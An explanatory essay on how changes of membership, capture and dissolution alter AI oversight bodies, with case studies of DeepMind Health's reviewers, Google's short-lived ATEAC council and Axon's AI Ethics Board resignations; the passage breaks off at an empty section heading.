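# How changes of membership alter AI oversight bodies

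## What AI oversight bodies are and how a change of members changes them

An AI oversight body is a group outside day-to-day management that reviews, advises on or can block decisions about artificial intelligence. AI companies have set up such groups to check their own products, and governments have set them up to regulate companies or to advise ministers and legislators. Some meet a few times a year and write recommendations, while others can stop the release of a system. Most decide by vote among a fairly small number of people, so a change of members can change what the body does even if its charter stays the same.

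### Four kinds of body

An advisory council has the least formal power. A company or ministry picks a group of experts, asks for their opinion and remains free to ignore it. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI, is one example. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, distinguish internal boards, made up of employees, from external ones. Employees know the organisation and get information easily, but senior management can disband their board at will, and they have little protection if they press for unwelcome measures. Outsiders are more independent but slower to learn what goes on inside the organisation. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding. In April 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with that power, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about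 content on Facebook and Instagram. Even then, the worst legal consequence for a company that disobeys is liability for breach of contract. Councils without binding powers have to rely on publicity and the threat of resignation.

A board committee consists of directors, who already hold legal authority over the company. It can demand reports from executives and, if the full board has given it the power, overrule them. Few AI companies have a board committee for AI oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks and found board-level oversight of those risks at only three: OpenAI, the South Korean company Naver and, in a weaker form, Anthropic.

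The trustees of a trust that elects some or all of a company's directors influence the company mainly through those directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the leading example, and Stelling and colleagues found no other clear oversight body outside the board at any of the twelve companies. New trustees may take a while to make a difference, because they have to wait for a board seat to open.

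A law or government decision establishes public commissions and expert panels. Commissions can often make rules, grant licences or impose penalties, while expert panels usually just report. Politicians or officials appoint the members, so an election can change the membership even when nothing has happened in the industry. Much of the older research on how overseers change is about one such commission, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads.

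### Formal and effective mandate

A body's formal mandate is what its charter, contract or founding law allows it to do, and its effective mandate is what it actually examines, says and stops. Outsiders often see only the formal mandate. For instance, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the authority to halt the release of a model, according to Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee's chair declined to say whether it had ever used that authority.

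Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less than it has written down. Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its test results, although it had promised in its policy to share evaluation results. Without an independent audit, outsiders cannot tell a careful company that documents little from a careless one that documents a lot.

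An oversight board's effective mandate, meaning what it can and will do in practice, depends partly on procedure. Schuett and colleagues warn that if the required majority is too high, a board may be unable to adopt certain decisions, which biases it towards inaction. A board that can meet only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency. The rest depends on which questions the members ask, how much time they give and how willing they are to confront the company. Membership drift is a change in the effective mandate that results from a change of members, whether or not anyone amends the charter.

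### Five routes of change

The simplest way membership changes is that members leave, because their terms end, they resign or someone removes them. Terms on Meta's Oversight Board last three years and can be renewed up to twice. Members may also resign in protest. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned after the company announced a plan for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member require a special majority and a special reason, and that no one be removed for a substantive decision. Without such a rule, members might soften their decisions to keep their seats.

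The effect of replacing members depends heavily on who chooses the new ones. A company that fills every vacancy can change a body's direction over the years without amending its charter, so Schuett and colleagues consider a board more independent if it appoints its own later members. However, the members of such a board may keep choosing people like themselves.

Unfilled seats can affect what a body is able to decide. Many bodies have a quorum, the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid, and enough vacancies can leave a body unable to decide anything. The effect of vacancies also depends on how the body defines a majority. If a ten-seat board needs a majority of all its seats, a motion needs six votes however many members attend, so an empty seat has the same effect as a vote against. If the board needs only a majority of those present, four votes are enough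 at a meeting of seven.

Dissolution removes the body altogether, as when Google shut down an outside AI council in 2019, a week after announcing it. A company can get a similar result more quietly if it stops calling meetings.

The fifth route, capture, needs no change in the list of names. The same people keep their seats, and their judgement moves.

### How capture works

Capture is the process by which overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee. The economic theory of capture dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. On Stigler's account, an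 industry benefits from the state's power to coerce because that power can bring subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products and fix prices. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railroads most on short hauls, and the limits did tend to be stricter in states where the average rail haul was short. They were looser where farmers, a powerful lobby, had more trucks.

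Material reward is the form of capture closest to Stigler's theory. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, lists the usual channels as bribes, an agency's dependence on the firms it regulates for funding, and the prospect of a better-paid job in the industry. The fee for serving on a company's ethics board may be enough to capture a member. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums, paid from a trust that Meta funds. Such pay buys serious work from busy people, but it also gives them an income they could lose.

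Overseers can also depend on the people they oversee for information, which can bias their decisions even when everyone acts in good faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, names rapid innovation, concentrated resources and an industry that knows more than its regulators as conditions that favour capture, and finds all of them in AI. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. Company directors have a milder version of this problem, since many work part-time and rely on information from management.

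The hardest form to pin down is a shared outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people whom they see as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. The experiments he cites offer some support. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another study, players who had been labelled "star", in effect at random, received better offers of money from the others. Kwak also describes a new consumer protection agency's visit to a large financial institution in 2010, where a man who worked for the bank's regulator told an executive "No, I'm one of you" after the executive mistook him for a member of the visiting team.

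Laboratory games differ considerably from the work of a rule-making agency, and Kwak concedes that in most cases no one can prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several possible reasons for their beliefs. Capture also comes in degrees. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves some. They expect the weak form to be common, so a partly captured body may still be worth keeping.

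### A worked example: the median member

Suppose a panel of five decides by simple majority how cautious a company must be before it releases an AI system, on a scale from 1 to 10. The members' preferred levels are 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. Each member likes a proposal less the further it is from their own level, which theorists call having single-peaked preferences. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median position wins under these conditions; Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, goes through the proof. Here the median is 6, which beats any lower proposal with the votes of the members at 6, 7 and 8, and any higher one with the votes of the members at 3, 4 and 6.

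| What happens | Scores in order | Level that prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 6 |
| A 4 replaces the 8 | 3, 4, 4, 6, 7 | 4 |
| A 7 replaces the 8 | 3, 4, 6, 7, 7 | 6 |
| The 8 leaves and the seat stays empty | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 4 or 6, by casting vote |
| The 7 and the 8 both resign | 3, 4, 6 | 4 |

The charter is the same in every row. As long as the median member stays, a replacement changes the panel's standard only if the newcomer is on the other side of the median from the person who left. So replacing the member at 8 with someone at 7 changes nothing, while replacing them with someone at 4 lowers the standard by two points. The size of the drop depends on the existing member next below the median. If that member had been at 5 instead of 4, the same swap would have lowered the standard only to 5.

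With one seat empty, a vote between 4 and 6 ties two to two, and the chair's casting vote decides it. The result is 4 if the chair is one of the two less cautious members and 6 otherwise, so a vacancy can leave the decision to one person. As the last row shows, if the two most cautious members resign in protest, the panel moves exactly as far as an opponent could have moved it by replacing one of them.

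The model leaves out persuasion, control of the agenda and expertise. A real member at 8 who argues well may pull two colleagues upwards, and her departure then changes more than one vote. Grofman, in *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*, studies how committee members can gain by adding or deleting options, changing the order of votes and voting against their real preferences. If the chair of the original panel offers only 3 and 8, then 8 wins, because the member at 6 is closer to it. A very cautious member who cannot interpret a test result may also approve a dangerous system by mistake.

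*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) points out that Black's result does not extend to choices that differ in more than one dimension. An AI panel may face such a choice when it has to settle both how much testing to require and how widely to release a system. There may then be no option that beats all the others, and the order of votes can matter as much as the membership.

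### Why turnover is not in itself a fault

A body whose members never change has problems too. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more inclined it will be "to take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter is only an interested observer's prediction, not proof that the commission did so. But the prediction fits Kwak's mechanisms, since friendships and a shared outlook take time to form, and new members arrive without them unless they come from the industry.

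New members can also bring knowledge that a body lacks. Schuett and colleagues expect most AI ethics boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and they doubt that most members could review a company's risk management, which takes a very specific skill. A company council set up to discuss principles may need different members once it has to judge test results. In the example, replacing a member at 8 who cannot follow the evidence with a member at 7 who can leaves the median unchanged and probably improves the decisions.

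### What would show that the members made the difference

If an oversight body objects less often after two new members join, the new members may be the cause. Or the company may have had fewer risky products to review, the law may have changed, or executives may have begun to withhold documents. Researchers who study regulatory capture have long struggled with this sort of problem. Carpenter and Moss say that anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy shifted away from that interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately in a way that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift.

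A claim of membership drift should be tested with similar care. It should start from a record of the body's earlier work that is specific enough to compare with later work, such as the number of releases it reviewed and the conditions it set. The record should change after the new members arrive and not before, in similar cases, while the charter, budget and access to information stay the same. The best evidence would be votes or minutes showing that the new members decided outcomes that would have gone the other way with their predecessors. If the members who stayed also began to vote differently, persuasion, capture or outside events become more likely explanations.

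When a member dies or a term ends on schedule, the timing is unrelated to the body's current disputes, so a change in its work soon afterwards is fairly strong evidence of the successor's influence. A change after a protest resignation is much weaker evidence, because the dispute that led the member to resign may itself have changed the body's work. Comparing the body with a similar one that kept its members over the same months would help to separate the successor's effect from that of the dispute.

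Changes in the written rules can also look like drift. Between February and August 2025, xAI revised its safety policy, changing "would" to "may" in several statements about its own actions and dropping a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues observe that when a company gives no reasons for such revisions, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. An oversight body working under the revised policy might well do less even with the same members. Direct evidence of how members voted is usually hard to get. Even Meta's Oversight Board, one of the more open of these bodies, does not publish its minutes. Most claims about a change of members therefore have to rest on dates, published decisions and former members' public statements.

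## Google's outside panels: the DeepMind Health reviewers and the 2019 advisory council

Between November 2018 and April 2019, Google and its London subsidiary DeepMind moved to close two panels of outside experts, neither of which had the power to block anything. The first had scrutinised DeepMind's work with British hospitals for more than two years and had just begun to replace a third of its members. The second, a council meant to advise Google on AI in general, lasted nine days and never met.

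### The DeepMind Health reviewers

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, began working in July 2015 with the Royal Free, a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests suggest acute kidney injury. The app used a standard NHS formula and no AI. The Royal Free sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients in October and November 2015 so that the company could test the app. In February 2016, DeepMind created a health division, DeepMind Health, and announced a panel of nine Independent Reviewers. Two months later, *New Scientist* published an article criticizing the data deal, so the reviewers faced a public controversy almost from the start.

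Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, chose the reviewers himself. In the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), he wrote that he had known none of them beforehand and had wanted people who "could be angry and critical". They elected Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, as their chair. The reviewers described how Suleyman chose them as ad hoc and wanted a better method for their successors.

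Their access was unusually broad for a company panel. They signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, could speak to the press whenever they liked, and set their own agenda. Their only duty was to publish an annual report. The reviewers were unpaid, but DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and they could hire anyone without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to increase the budget.

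Most of the DeepMind Health reviewers could not judge software security or data protection law, so they hired people who could. A security firm examined the app and the data centre and found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. A law firm read DeepMind's unredacted contracts. Ergonomics consultants found, among other things, that clinicians could not use the app's screen while wearing surgical gloves. A panel with its own budget can partly make up for the gaps in skill that Schuett and colleagues expected on ethics boards.

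But even with the help of hired experts, not every reviewer fully understood the company's work. Quartz reported that after a press briefing on the first report, DeepMind got in touch to correct a remark by one reviewer, Eileen Burbidge, and clarify that Streams used no AI. The written report was correct on this point, so the confusion was probably hers and not the whole panel's.

### What the reviewers criticised

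The first report, published in July 2017, dealt mainly with the patient records. The panel's lawyers concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a "data processor", handling the records on the Royal Free's behalf, which left the hospital legally responsible for the transfer. The reviewers accepted this and declined to comment further on data protection. They criticised the original agreement with the hospital as unclear and thought DeepMind had done too little to address public fears about its links with Google. They asked it to publish all future contracts with public bodies.

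The day before the report came out, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. That ruling against the hospital is consistent with the panel's legal advice. The privacy campaigners medConfidential complained that the reviewers had answered "none of the obvious questions" about unlawful copying of data. The complaint was partly fair, because the reviewers treated the transfer as a question of legal responsibility and avoided saying whether DeepMind should have accepted so many records. In its response to the ruling, DeepMind criticised itself more than the reviewers had, admitting that it had underestimated the complexity of the rules on patient data and had thought too little about its accountability to patients and the public.

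A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) used its second report to set out twelve principles for companies in health technology, and DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it by them. The reviewers wanted to know how the division meant to make money, and warned that people would suspect a hidden motive if it did not explain. They also worried that hospitals might become locked into its systems, although they praised its use of open data standards. They noticed that DeepMind's website promised never to connect patient data to Google accounts or services, while its breast screening research project was going to use Google's cloud. They thought there were good security reasons for using it, but asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what the promise covered.

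Many of DeepMind's commitments went further than the law required, and the reviewers asked whether Google's parent company, Alphabet, could order the division to break them. They also asked, if the managers left, "how much could a new CEO alter what has been agreed today?" They recommended that DeepMind look for ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leaders or a decision by its owners.

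The panel had some effect. DeepMind published its contracts with two more hospital trusts and worked through the security weaknesses the panel's experts had found. It also set up a user group of more than 50 patients and carers, and the reviewers thought public engagement had changed more than any other part of its work. Some of this might have happened anyway, because the regulator and the press were also pressing for such changes. The security fixes are easier to credit to the panel, since it had commissioned the tests. On DeepMind's relationship with Google, though, the reviewers found the same gap in communication in 2018 that they had reported in 2017. They seem to have had more influence on matters DeepMind Health could settle by itself than on those involving its parent company.

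### New reviewers and a new parent division

The reviewers were originally appointed for one year, but they soon decided this was too short to understand such a complex field. In 2017 they proposed staggered three-year terms, with no more than a third of the panel leaving in any year. They also asked for pay, because the workload was too heavy for people whose employers would not donate their time. They wanted the pay to come with fixed terms and a more independent method of appointment.

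The reviewers got the pay, £6,157 a year, but little independence. Under the 2018 arrangements, they would serve one-year terms, normally for up to three years. The panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's Head of Applied AI would make the final decision. At DeepMind's request, the panel also agreed to give at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside its annual report. DeepMind now had a formal veto over new members and paid a fee that a reviewer could lose at the end of any year, although Suleyman had also chosen the original members, and notice gives a company a chance to correct errors.

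Mike Bracken, Martin Bromiley and Richard Horton were due to leave the panel. It announced that their replacements would be the barrister David Lock, Maxine Mackintosh of the network OneHealthTech, and Jeremy Taylor of the patients' organisation National Voices. Huppert was stepping down as chair because of the panel's term limit. With a third of the seats changing hands, comparing the panel's later work with its published principles and two earlier reports would have been a useful test of membership drift, but the panel closed before its next annual report was due.

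On 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018) that the Streams team would join Google. They promised that hospitals would keep control of patient data, but did not mention the reviewers. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. A spokesperson told the Financial Times (article preserved as BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*) that the panel had been a structure for a British entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure in the future" for a global one. The health team formally joined Google in September 2019 (DeepMind, 2019).

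The company's explanation is plausible. It had agreed to three new reviewers only months earlier, which it probably would not have done if it had already wanted to silence the panel. The contracts with hospitals and the data protection laws still applied, and Huppert said he was confident that Google would handle the data judiciously. But scrutiny of British patients' data was just as useful after the reorganisation, and Google could have kept the panel to provide it. Julia Powles, a legal researcher at New York University, argued that DeepMind's promise to keep the data apart from Google had been meaningless without a contract behind it. The panel also depended on the company's goodwill, and a decision by DeepMind's owners ended it five months after the reviewers had asked whether voluntary commitments could survive such a decision.

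### The nine-day council

Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, or ATEAC, on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019), Google's head of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider hard questions under the company's AI Principles, a set of ethical rules from June 2018. The council would meet four times that year, and Google would publish a summary of the discussions. It could make recommendations but could not enforce them. Walker also said that Google wanted to sit down with the members and see what agenda they would set (The Japan Times, 2019).

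There were eight members:

| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Economist and privacy researcher, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Bubacarr Bah | Mathematician, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences |
| Joanna Bryson | AI and psychology researcher, University of Bath |
| William Burns | Former US deputy secretary of state |
| De Kai | Computer scientist, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
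| Luciano Floridi | Philosopher, University of Oxford |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive of Trumbull, a drone company |
| Kay Coles James | President of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank |

Acquisti withdrew within days. *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, by O'Brien and Lerman, reports that he wrote on Twitter that the council was not the right forum for him to work on fairness and inclusion in AI, and that he declined to elaborate when the Associated Press asked. People have often counted his departure as a protest against James, but his statement is equally consistent with an objection to the council's weakness.

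On 1 April a group of employees calling themselves Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter demanding James's removal. They described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). More than 1,000 employees had signed by the next day (Silicon Republic, *Staff protest anti-LGBTQ member of Google’s AI ethics council*, 2019), and the count eventually reached 2,476 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, 2019).

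Gibbens attracted a separate objection. Google had earlier dropped a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video after employees protested, and Vox reported that her appointment had reopened the argument about military uses of AI (quoted in Common Dreams, 2019). Her biography in Google's announcement (2019) described her work on the US Air Force's Global Hawk drone and her company's business in energy and defence. However, the letter asked Google to remove only James.

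Critics also pressed the remaining members to resign, but Bryson refused. Common Dreams, again citing Vox, reported that she said of James that she claimed to know worse things about another member. She described herself as a liberal but told the Associated Press that political diversity on the council made sense and that she did not believe Google had set it up just for show.

Google dissolved the council on 4 April. In a note added to the original announcement, the company wrote that ATEAC "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment. Piper (2019) first reported the decision for Vox in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. Only one member had left, whereas most of Axon's board resigned three years later. The council's first meeting was still a few weeks away. Bryson (2019) writes in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the members had expected to spend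 a full day of that meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition.

### Whose views belong on an ethics panel?

The employees who opposed James argued that Google could not claim to support its transgender staff while giving a place on an ethics council to someone who, in their view, wanted to erase transgender people from public life. They also thought that by appointing her, Google endorsed her views. Jake Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher at the institute Data & Society, made a more practical argument in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. He said that the people most exposed to harm from automated classification are often politically marginal, so a company that overlooks hostility towards them has misunderstood what governing the technology involves. This bears directly on the council's first task, because face recognition software that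 labels people as men or women can easily misclassify transgender people.

Lack of technical knowledge is a weaker argument against James. Her official biography lists long experience in government and none in AI, but the same is true of Burns, whose appointment caused no comparable protest. The council never met, so nobody can say how James would have advised Google on face recognition or anything else. The case against her therefore rests on her earlier statements and the positions of the organisation she led. Whether that is enough depends on what an ethics panel is for. Hostility to some of the people a technology may harm is disqualifying if members are there to represent those people, but much less clearly so if they are there to expose a company to the range of opinion in the country.

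Google had the second purpose in mind, at least in part. According to the employees' letter, which Boing Boing (2019) excerpted, the person who took credit for appointing James said she was there for "diversity of thought". The employees called this "a weaponization of the language of diversity", but Bryson thought it reasonable to include people from across the political spectrum. James was the only member from an avowedly conservative organisation, so removing her without a replacement would have left American conservatives with no obvious representative. An AI company's policies affect conservatives too, and a conservative government may have to regulate the company.

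But the protest was against particular views, not conservatives in general. Even The Federalist (2019), a conservative magazine that defended James, wrote that the objection seemed to be mainly to the Heritage Foundation's position on gender identity. Google could have looked for another conservative who had not made the same statements. That would have kept some range of political opinion, though it would still have excluded a position that many conservatives regard as central. Ending the council removed James and all the other members, so it did not preserve any of that range.

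Those arguing over the council also treated diversity as mostly a matter of left and right. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted people with direct experience of the harms to have a say. The philosopher Patrick Lin complained that only one of the eight members was a philosopher, and compared this to a council on AI law with a single lawyer. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute and Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, both wanted companies to explain how they chose members. Because Google had not published its criteria, critics could not argue about whether James met them, and the argument was bound to centre on her personally.

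Some critics thought it hardly mattered who sat on the council. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its military work, told the Associated Press that oversight with no authority to restrain a company looked like a publicity exercise. Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of products that engineers revise continuously, and Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness wanted a group that could reject projects. Adam Greenfield, a writer on technology, thought that no advisory panel would ever block what the market demanded and that the council's end might be for the best.

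The critics were right about the council's formal powers, but they may have underrated what advice can do. Google sometimes changed course under pressure from people with no formal authority over it, as it did with the Pentagon contract. The DeepMind Health reviewers had no veto either, but they got weaknesses repaired and some commitments extended because they had a budget, access to documents and the right to publish. ATEAC was formally much weaker. Its announcement mentioned neither a budget nor access to internal documents, and Google itself was going to publish the summary of the council's discussions. Still, Bryson's account of the face recognition meeting suggests that Google meant to show the members at least one unfinished policy, and she wrote that the staff she spoke to seemed deeply worried about the technology. A day of expert criticism might have been useful while the policy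 was still unfinished.

The council was just as weak on 26 March as on 4 April, so its lack of power doesn't explain why it ended when it did either. The dispute over its members was what had changed between those dates. The petition asked Google to remove James. Google closed the whole council instead, and so never had to say whether it thought her unfit.

### What Google used instead

Google promised in its closing note to find other ways to get outside opinions, but it named no successor to the council. It still had the internal review process that ATEAC was supposed to supplement. By 2025 the main review groups were two councils inside Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's leading AI models, and company executives led both. The Responsibility and Safety Council assessed research and projects against the AI Principles, and the AGI Safety Council, under Shane Legg, another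 of DeepMind's founders, advised on the dangers of much more powerful future systems.

These groups see much more of Google's work than ATEAC would have seen in four meetings, but they are less independent of management. Stelling and colleagues found no board-level oversight of catastrophic risks at Google DeepMind and no clear oversight body outside the board.

A change of members is also harder for outsiders to notice in an internal group. The DeepMind Health reviewers named their replacements in a public report, and Acquisti announced his own departure from ATEAC. But Google can move an executive off an internal council in an ordinary reorganisation, and outsiders may never learn that a member who used to object has left.

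## Axon's AI Ethics Board: mass resignation and a new council

Axon makes Tasers, body cameras and software for the police. In 2018 it set up an AI Ethics Board of outside experts, and a year later it followed their advice to keep face recognition off its cameras. In June 2022 nine members resigned together over a plan to station Taser-armed drones in schools, and by September Axon had started a new council with different members and a narrower job. The company has since returned to face recognition, so we can compare how it dealt with each body on the same technology.

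### How the board worked

Axon says more than 95% of state and local police agencies in the United States use its technology, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). That reach attracted the board's members, who hoped to influence policing well beyond one company. They described their work in the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The board had eleven members by then, including Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University who later chaired the board, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and Kathleen O'Toole, a former police chief of Seattle.

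Axon picked the first members after consulting some of them. It also invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined. On 26 April 2018, the day the board first met, 42 organisations sent it an open letter. They called live face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical and wrote that the board's work would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities, including former prisoners.

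The first members suggested later ones and the sitting board ratified them, so the board partly chose its own members. Some members worried about this and wanted clearer rules. Axon (2019) announced three new members that March, including O'Toole, and Biometric Update reported three more a year later in *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*.

Each member could take $15,000 a year, including a $5,000 fee and $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University that Friedman directs, to help staff the board and prepare the report. The board had no power to approve or block products. Its operating principles were promises from Axon. The most important was to discuss with the board, before launch, any product that raised ethical concerns. Axon also promised to explain its algorithms and the data behind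 them. The members said Axon had answered every request for information.

Members signed limited non-disclosure agreements that barred them from discussing a product during development but let them discuss it freely once Axon made it public. If Axon dropped a product, the information stayed confidential. The agreements put off some of the civil rights advocates Axon had invited. The members thought the restriction worthwhile because engineers talked to them openly about unfinished work. But the board could not warn the public about a product until Axon had announced it.

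### The decision on face recognition

In its 2019 report, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. At a minimum, the technology first had to become far more accurate and work equally well across races, ethnicities and genders. The board also said that no city or state should adopt it without an open, democratic process, and that its benefits had to be clear before anyone discussed a particular product. The members asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching, which compares a face with a database of known people, but they did not permanently rule out face recognition.

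Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, agreed that the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", as Complex quoted him. The promise was weaker than the one the board had asked for, and it required little change from Axon in the short run. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, and it continued its laboratory research on the technology.

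Other results are better evidence of the board's influence than the face recognition promise, because in each case Axon changed something it was already doing. According to the members who later resigned, Axon withdrew a new tool for collecting data from social media websites. The *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report* attributes several changes to the board's advice, including the appointment of a vice president for community impact and the use of the board's list of ethical questions in product development. These are all the members' own claims.

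### The drone plan and the resignations

The board spent more than a year discussing Project ION, Axon's idea for a drone that could fire a Taser. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small trial, in which police would use the drone only when it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. Members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need. They had just begun writing a public report on the subject.

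In late May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) quotes the company as saying, "Now is the time to make this technology a reality". Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers because they would be installed in schools and other public places, where AI-monitored cameras would trigger them.

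The board had never considered this use. It had voted on a drone for police officers to use when they might otherwise shoot someone, but Axon was now proposing a permanent network of drones and cameras in schools. Members had also warned the company for years against real-time, persistent surveillance. Some knew of the proposal before Axon announced it and tried to stop it. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, which the operating principles required.

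Nine members resigned on 6 June and gave their reasons in a joint letter, which the Policing Project published as *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They wrote that the drones had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings, that the surveillance would harm communities of colour in particular, and that the announcement struck many of them as "trading on the tragedy" of Uvalde and of an earlier shooting in Buffalo. They had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before, but this time it had bypassed its commitment to consult them, and they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

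Published figures for the board's size range from eleven to thirteen, the higher figure coming from Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). The Markup gives twelve, which matches the number of people who voted on the trial. If that is right, at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for the trial, since only eight had voted against it. That member cannot have left out of opposition to Taser drones as such, so the school plan or the lack of consultation must have mattered more.

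Before the resignations, Smith told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead because the drone could save lives, and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety (*Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, MPR News, 2022). On the day the nine members resigned, he said that the announcement had been meant to "initiate a conversation on this as a potential solution" and that Axon was pausing the project to consult more widely (Fronteras Desk).

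Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. In April 2023 the company wrote on its website that it saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" payloads, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September a spokesperson told The Markup that the Taser drone was still in early research and that Axon had nothing for sale. The company had also removed the old board's reports and recommendations from its website.

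### The Ethics and Equity Advisory Council

Axon set up the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in the United States in September 2022 and announced a British branch in October (Axon, 2022). The company calls the council independent, but The Markup reported that an Axon executive vice president led it. The old board had an outside chair, and its sitting members ratified new ones. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that wanted Axon to give up the Taser drone, complained that Smith still had not committed to following the new council's advice, though he had never promised to follow the old board's advice either.

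The council's members know much more than the board's did about how policing affects ordinary people. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, an undated page, has biographies of eight American and seven British members. They include Devon Simmons, who began his degree in prison, and Bertha Purnell, a former nurse who became a community advocate after gun violence killed her son. The 42 organisations had asked for people like them in 2018, and the council answers that criticism better than the board did. The council also has academics, including Broderick Turner, who studies how body camera video affects people's judgement of police encounters.

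None of the fifteen biographies describes experience building AI systems, whereas the old board had several technologists. Someone who has been in prison may understand very well what a false match could do to a person's life. But the council would probably need outside help to find out whether Axon's test results understate the number of false matches, just as the DeepMind Health reviewers needed help with software security.

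Reporting on the council's work has gradually become part of Axon's own reporting. In September 2023 The Markup found neither reports from the council nor its operating principles on Axon's website, and Axon declined to make members available for interview. Axon later released a year-end report on the council's work in 2023. The following year it replaced this with a broader report on responsible innovation, which also covers its Community Impact Team. The old board had written its reports under its own name, with staff from the Policing Project.

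Neither body could block a product. The larger difference in their power is what Axon promised to show them. Axon had promised to bring every ethically risky new product to the board before launch, but the council advises on "a limited number of early stage products per year". Axon can therefore keep a controversial product from the council without breaking any such promise. The older promise did not stop Smith in 2022, but it gave the members who resigned a specific breach to cite.

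### Police reports, drones and faces

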